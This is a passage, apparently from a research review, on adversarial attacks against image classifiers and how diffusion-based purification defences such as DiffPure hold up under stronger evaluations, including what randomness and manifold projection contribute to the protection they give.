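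Diffusion models raised hopes again because they represent natural images much better. A defence called DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation found about 47%, and *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83% by attacking the whole process using its full gradient.

Much of the remaining protection comes from randomness. DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so an attack designed for one draw may fail on the next. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced a test in which the attacker knows the random draws, and accuracy under this kind of test was 16.8%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports 23.7% in a similar test. Real attackers usually know less than this, but these figures are better for judging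 the off-manifold view because they measure the protection from the projection itself. *TARO* (2026) reports that a newer attack, which makes smooth changes without a limit in the usual norms, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion defences to 0.0%.

Diffusion defences don't restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 afterwards. With the random draws fixed, however, purification moved the images near a given photograph much closer together, reducing their typical distance from the group's centre from 1.00 to 0.24. Stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy. With one sampling method, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3% as stronger purification reduced the remaining share of a small random perturbation from 55% to 20%.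 *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification mostly smooths the system's response and rarely reverses the perturbation.

According to the theoretical analysis in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, diffusion models shrink perturbations that leave the manifold and largely preserve those along it. This gives the off-manifold view some support, because this compression should help very little if errors along the manifold were the main weakness. But the compression also shrinks fine patterns that hardly vary across real images, including any that carry information about the class, so the feature-based view could explain the improvement as well.

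The failures are harder to interpret because they could mean that natural images have errors nearby on the manifold, or only that the model of the manifold is poor. A generator may produce unnatural images that the network misclassifies, or the projection may choose the wrong natural image. An attacker can also search for errors in the larger function formed by the projection and the classifier together.

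Knowing the manifold exactly removes the first of these difficulties. With the generated letters of Stutz and colleagues, projection almost always recovered the original picture, which suggests it could undo most ordinary attacks on that dataset. However, they gave the search the correct letter and font, which a defender wouldn't know. A fair test of projection would search every letter and font and let the attacker target the projection and the classifier together.
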